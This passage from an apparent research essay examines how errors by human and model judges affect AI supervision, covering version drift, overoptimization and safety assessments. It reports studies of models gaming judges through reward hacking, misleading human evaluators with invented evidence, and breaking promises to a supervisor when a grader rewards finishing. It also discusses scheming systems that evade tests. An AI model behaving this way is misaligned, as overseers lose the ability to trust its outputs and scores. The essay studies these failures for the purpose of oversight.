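| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave about 17 of the 58 worthless model-written critiques a nearly perfect score. A judge could bring this number down to zero by lowering every rating, but that wouldn't improve its ranking of the critiques, so the trained model must also have learned to separate good critiques from bad ones, at least when the difference was large. It is less clear how well it distinguishes two reasonably good critiques, which researchers would often need it to do.

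The original model may have been giving extra credit for a fluent, confident style common in model-written text. Another possible explanation is that other model judges had helped select these critiques for the dataset, and some were included because those judges overrated them. The researchers describe this selection as fairly weak, and they didn't aim it at Qwen in particular.

To check whether training had only taught the model to dislike a certain style, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques. The improvement remained, so it didn't depend on the exact wording. But consistent ratings across paraphrases don't show that a judge is accurate, because rewriting had hardly changed the ratings even before training, when the model was giving top marks to worthless critiques. The researchers acknowledge that the model could be using some other superficial clue that survives paraphrasing.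 For example, a vague critique that never mentions a specific claim in the position remains vague when reworded or translated into Mandarin.

A stronger check would change the argument but keep the style. Someone could take a sound critique, reverse one step so that it no longer follows, and see whether the rating drops. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument are close to a natural version of this test, because they open with the same sentence and only one is right.

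The trained judge also learns its raters' standards. Emery Cooper is the only rater for more than half of the critiques in LMCA, so a model that learns the ratings perfectly will mainly reproduce one person's judgments. The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to argue better. They expect those models to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but they have not yet tested what happens.

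### A judge that changes overnight

Human judges usually drift gradually as they get tired or more generous. A model with fixed parameters doesn't, and if it produces ratings the way the trained Qwen judge does, it will give the same text the same rating next year. But most people use models through a company's service, where the judge can change suddenly when the company releases a new version. It can also change when somebody edits the prompt.

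Five successive versions of Claude Opus, released between November 2025 and July 2026, scored 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51% on TASTE. The differences are small enough to be noise, so they don't show that the judge got better or worse, but its verdicts did change. The score rose ten points between versions 4.6 and 4.8, so at least nine of the 92 verdicts changed, and probably more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. A funder who switched versions halfway through a pile of applications would have treated the two halves differently.

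A new version may also use the scale differently, even if it ranks texts just as well. Schreiber and Goldstein's two model judges differed by more than two points out of ten, and an LMCA score wouldn't reveal a shift like that between versions. Such a shift would matter a lot to a company that sent every safety argument rated below 7 to a human reviewer.

A refusal can change which model is judging, and the change is easy to miss. Fable 5 refused to answer some of the TASTE questions. Baig and colleagues instead used its answer to the same question with the pair in the other order or at a lower effort setting. As a last resort, they used an answer from Opus 4.8. They substituted answers for 9 of the 184 combinations of pair and prompt in the main test. Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5 when Fable 5 refused a question in their index. Both groups disclosed the substitutions, but a system that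 switches models automatically after a refusal might not notify its user. The refused texts are also unlikely to be a random sample, and in AI safety they may be the ones about the most dangerous capabilities.

Checking for drift is much easier with a model than with a person, because a model can rate every old text again after each change, with no memory of its earlier scores. Rating all of them also avoids the misleading results that an auditor gets by picking mostly high or mostly low scores. The user needs to record the version, exact prompt, effort setting and order of the texts, and to compare the old and new ratings before relying on the new judge. The comparison has to happen while both versions are available, because nobody can run the old one again if the company withdraws it.

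## What judging error does to the supervision of AI

How much a judge's errors matter depends on what people do with the ratings. A funder can use them to choose among finished proposals, a developer can train a model to get high ratings, and a company can rely on them to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. A judge who is quite useful to the funder may dangerously mislead the company.

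### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose that the quality of research proposals follows a normal distribution. The best of ten random proposals will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A judge who picks the proposal with the highest rating gains less than that, because a top rating is usually partly luck. If the judges' errors are also normally distributed and unrelated to quality, and the judges share no bias, then

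expected gain = 1.54 × √reliability

The correlation between the ratings and quality is the square root of the reliability. The table's reliability values for panels come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Who picks | Reliability | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drawing lots | 0 | 0 |
| One judge | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Average of five judges | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Average of ten judges | 0.81 | 1.39 |
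| A perfect judge | 1 | 1.54 |

A single judge with a reliability of 0.30, about that of a NeurIPS reviewer, captures more than half of the possible gain. Noise wastes effort and causes the funder to miss some good proposals, but the funder still does far better than by choosing at random.

Having more proposals can make up for having fewer judges read each one. If five judges each read the same ten proposals, they do 50 readings, and the winner would be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If 50 proposals got one reading each instead, the winner would be almost as good, at 1.23. This could suit a funder who can have a model write 50 proposals cheaply, as long as the judges are equally severe.

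A shared bias reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, quality explained 30% of the variance in one judge's ratings, a shared bias 20% and noise 50%. Five such judges would gain 1.09 instead of 1.27, and no panel of them, however large, could gain more than 1.19. The loss is limited because the proposals are already finished and nobody has rewritten them to exploit the judges.

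The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which has few extreme values, so it is less reassuring if most of the value lies in a few outstanding proposals. NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. The gain is also measured in standard deviations, so it is worth little when the ten proposals are about equally good.

### Why training is harder on a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Random noise in the scores largely cancels out over thousands of answers, but a bias accumulates because it always pushes in the same direction.

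A tiny bias can become a large one. In an invented example, a judge gives an answer 0.1 points too much for every confident phrase, and each phrase also makes the answer 0.04 points worse by taking up space. The judge notices the lost quality, so each phrase raises the score by only 0.06 points. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of one point in quality and one phrase in confidence, the judge's scores correlate with quality at over 0.99. But a model that learns to add 50 phrases will score 3 points higher with an answer that is 2 points worse.

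Researchers could easily miss this bias when they test the judge. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, comparing 50 answers that have an extra phrase with 50 that don't gives a standard error of 0.2, which is too large to reliably detect a difference of 0.06. Over 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.02, so training can respond to a bias that was too small for the researchers to see.

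In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured what happens when optimisation goes too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. A large reward model stood in for the human judges, and its choices served to train smaller ones. When the researchers optimised answers against a small model, quality as measured by the large one first rose and then fell. For choosing the best of n answers, they found that

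gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from the model's usual ones, α the initial benefit of choosing, and β the harm from the judge's errors. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and falls to zero when d is twice that. Because d grows with the size of the pool, from about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers to 2.4 for the best of 1,000, choosing from a large enough pool can also backfire. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the last d in the formula.

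Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors must follow some other distribution or another mechanism was involved. A plausible mechanism is that optimisation produces unusual answers, which the judge rates much less accurately than ordinary ones.

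Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or to the distance d, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by at most about 41%. The formula fitted the paper's experiments closely, but they again used a larger reward model's scores as the truth. More comparisons also can't remove a bias that the human judges share.

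### From a small bias to a worse model

Researchers at Tsinghua University and their colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit a bias they had added to its scores. Their paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), treats a judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise, like the psychometric model of ratings. During training, they gave a small model a bonus whenever its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the model produced the feature more and more often, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

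The model discovered a bias sooner when the feature that the bias favored already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying when people judge arguments, because fluent and confident prose often accompanies good reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model didn't exploit the bias in the other two experiments because it produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

Judges have many biases that no one planted deliberately. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and used other models to judge whether each solution was correct. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps.

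| Source of the reward | Correct solutions | Solutions the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| The true answers | 61% → 65% | no judge |

The largest of these judges accepted a solution in which the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Weaker judges accepted more wrong solutions by the end of training. These are small models on easy problems, so the percentages won't apply to arguments about AI safety, but they show that approval rates can rise without any progress.

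Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind averaged eight votes from a weaker model judge for every solution. The reward kept rising even after accuracy began to fall, although adding an opponent to criticise each solution slowed this. The researchers knew when accuracy had peaked because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

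Training a model on human feedback can also teach it to mislead human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to check answers about long texts and 10 students to check computer programs. This training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The share of wrong reading answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment, and the share of incorrect programs they approved rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

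The evaluators had only three minutes per question or ten per program, and the models are now old. More time would probably help with many of the errors. But the tricks the models learned worked on these evaluators even though the models had trained on an automatic imitation of human approval, not on the evaluators' own verdicts.

### When a model considers what its grader wants

A model can learn to exploit a judge by accident, if training happens to reinforce a trick that works. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and produce that. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands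 of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
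|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It was important to set the grader against the leadership, because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The method also gave the right result for models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on neutral questions of programming style, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

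The results cover only programming tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. Both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than before, so the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. But the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would prefer. A model like that could do well on every honesty test that a judge scores, while its scores gave little evidence of how it behaves when it expects no grader.

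### Deciding that a system is safe

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know whether a safety argument is good enough, whereas a funder only needs to find the better proposals. Even the best of ten arguments is no use to the company if all ten have a fatal flaw. The company may also have no chance to correct a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it. If each assessment has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. In practice, a single mistake could also make the later assessments less reliable, because a system wrongly judged safe would help to write them.

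Human review removes only the errors that reviewers recognise. An agent may make some errors that no human would make. For example, it might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers could easily fix this but might not think to look for it. Other errors may be in arguments that no human can follow. Agents can also produce much more research than people have time to check carefully.

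Even if every paper is sound, someone has to combine their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. Each paper's test always clears a system that isn't scheming, but also clears a scheming one half the time. If the tests are independent and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the tests would clear any system. After ten clear results, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and 90 more from papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

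Agents and the people who review their work may share errors, just as model judges do. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment then depends on that agent's judgment of what is important.

Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this kind of correction, because they might learn that a safety assessment was wrong only from the disaster it was supposed to rule out.

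### How strong is this argument?

The most optimistic reply is that a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that people have a pretty good record of evaluating normal science, so they should be able to evaluate this kind of alignment research too. This is convincing for individual experiments, which other researchers can check and repeat. It is less convincing for using those experiments to decide whether to release a model, since nobody has a record of judging what tests on weaker models imply about much stronger ones. Carlsmith also accepts that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

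Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same problems. They also say that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and that forecasters and safety engineers already have methods for combining correlated evidence. Their argument therefore depends on AI errors being harder to spot than human ones. The experiments on training against a judge support part of this, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers of alignment research miss errors. They propose measuring this by having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with the help of AI.

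Developers might also avoid relying on flawed judgment by training agents on research tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of finished experiments, and hoping that the skill carries over to tasks that nobody can score. That transfer is hard to confirm. The fine-tuned judge of critiques, for instance, improved on new critiques, but researchers could tell only because experts had rated those too.

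Breaking a problem into smaller questions, as in debate, can help even if some of those questions are hard. Bowkis and colleagues agree that it helps as long as people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but they object that existing methods have no good way to combine those judgments when their uncertainties are correlated. A commenter on *Scalable oversight at Resolution* similarly argued that focusing on whether models can do tasks without clear criteria makes it easy to overlook the separate risk that similar models will make similar errors and nothing independent will correct them.

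Independent kinds of evidence would reduce that risk. If five of the ten papers in the example relied on a different theory, with a separate 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming would fall from 9% to 1.6%. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust a large collection of similar papers, but a weaker reason to think that no safety assessment could be reliable. The main difficulty is knowing whether two theories are independent.

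### Measuring instead of judging

Research may not need a judge of its quality where its results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score from three to five benchmarks and tried again.

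Each benchmark score was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On that benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

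For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed errors in their scores, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The hidden benchmark is better evidence, because the agents couldn't choose a method because it got a lucky score there.

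This process still relies on judgment. Some of the benchmarks use a model judge to grade answers, and the researchers chose the ten problems and decided which benchmarks measured them well. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for handing more research with measurable results to AI, partly to free people for these choices. But people can choose badly. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study of a real incident, found that current alignment tests don't cover most of the behaviours that led to it.

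It is also unclear whether the improvements would last in much stronger models. The fuller paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Testing larger models of today's kind is a useful check, but it can't show what would happen with a system that recognises the benchmark and behaves well only there, so someone still has to judge how far the result applies to such a system.

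### What a project should report

Researchers who rely on judges should report who the judges were, what they knew about the subject, and how many ratings each one supplied. Baig and colleagues did this for their proposal benchmark, where two people supplied most of the labels. For a model judge, researchers should report the exact version, the prompt, and what happened when the model refused to answer.

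The project should report agreement with the table of counts and a figure corrected for chance, both from before anyone discussed or removed cases. It should also report what share of cases it dropped and why. Otherwise, readers may assume that a figure for the clearest cases, such as the 77% agreement on proposal pairs, applies to all cases.

The project should also test the judge on texts not used to adjust it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a model judge until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15 with the same results, the judge matched about 41% of the other 39.

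The report should also include blind repeat ratings by the same judges. For a model judge, these should cover both orders of each pair and any new version of the model.

If a project uses the ratings to train another model, it should keep checking the judge during training, because the judge's accuracy on the original texts may no longer apply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of models exploiting their tests state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole.

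Finally, judges should face wrong arguments that someone has made as persuasive as possible, mixed with sound ones so that judges can't score well by rejecting everything. The project should report how many wrong arguments they accepted separately from how many sound ones they rejected, because Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a judge's average accuracy did not predict whether training would exploit that judge. The test also has to be fairly large. Judges who catch all of 30 planted errors could still be missing almost 10% of such errors, and they would have to catch about 300 without a miss to show that their miss rate is below 1%.
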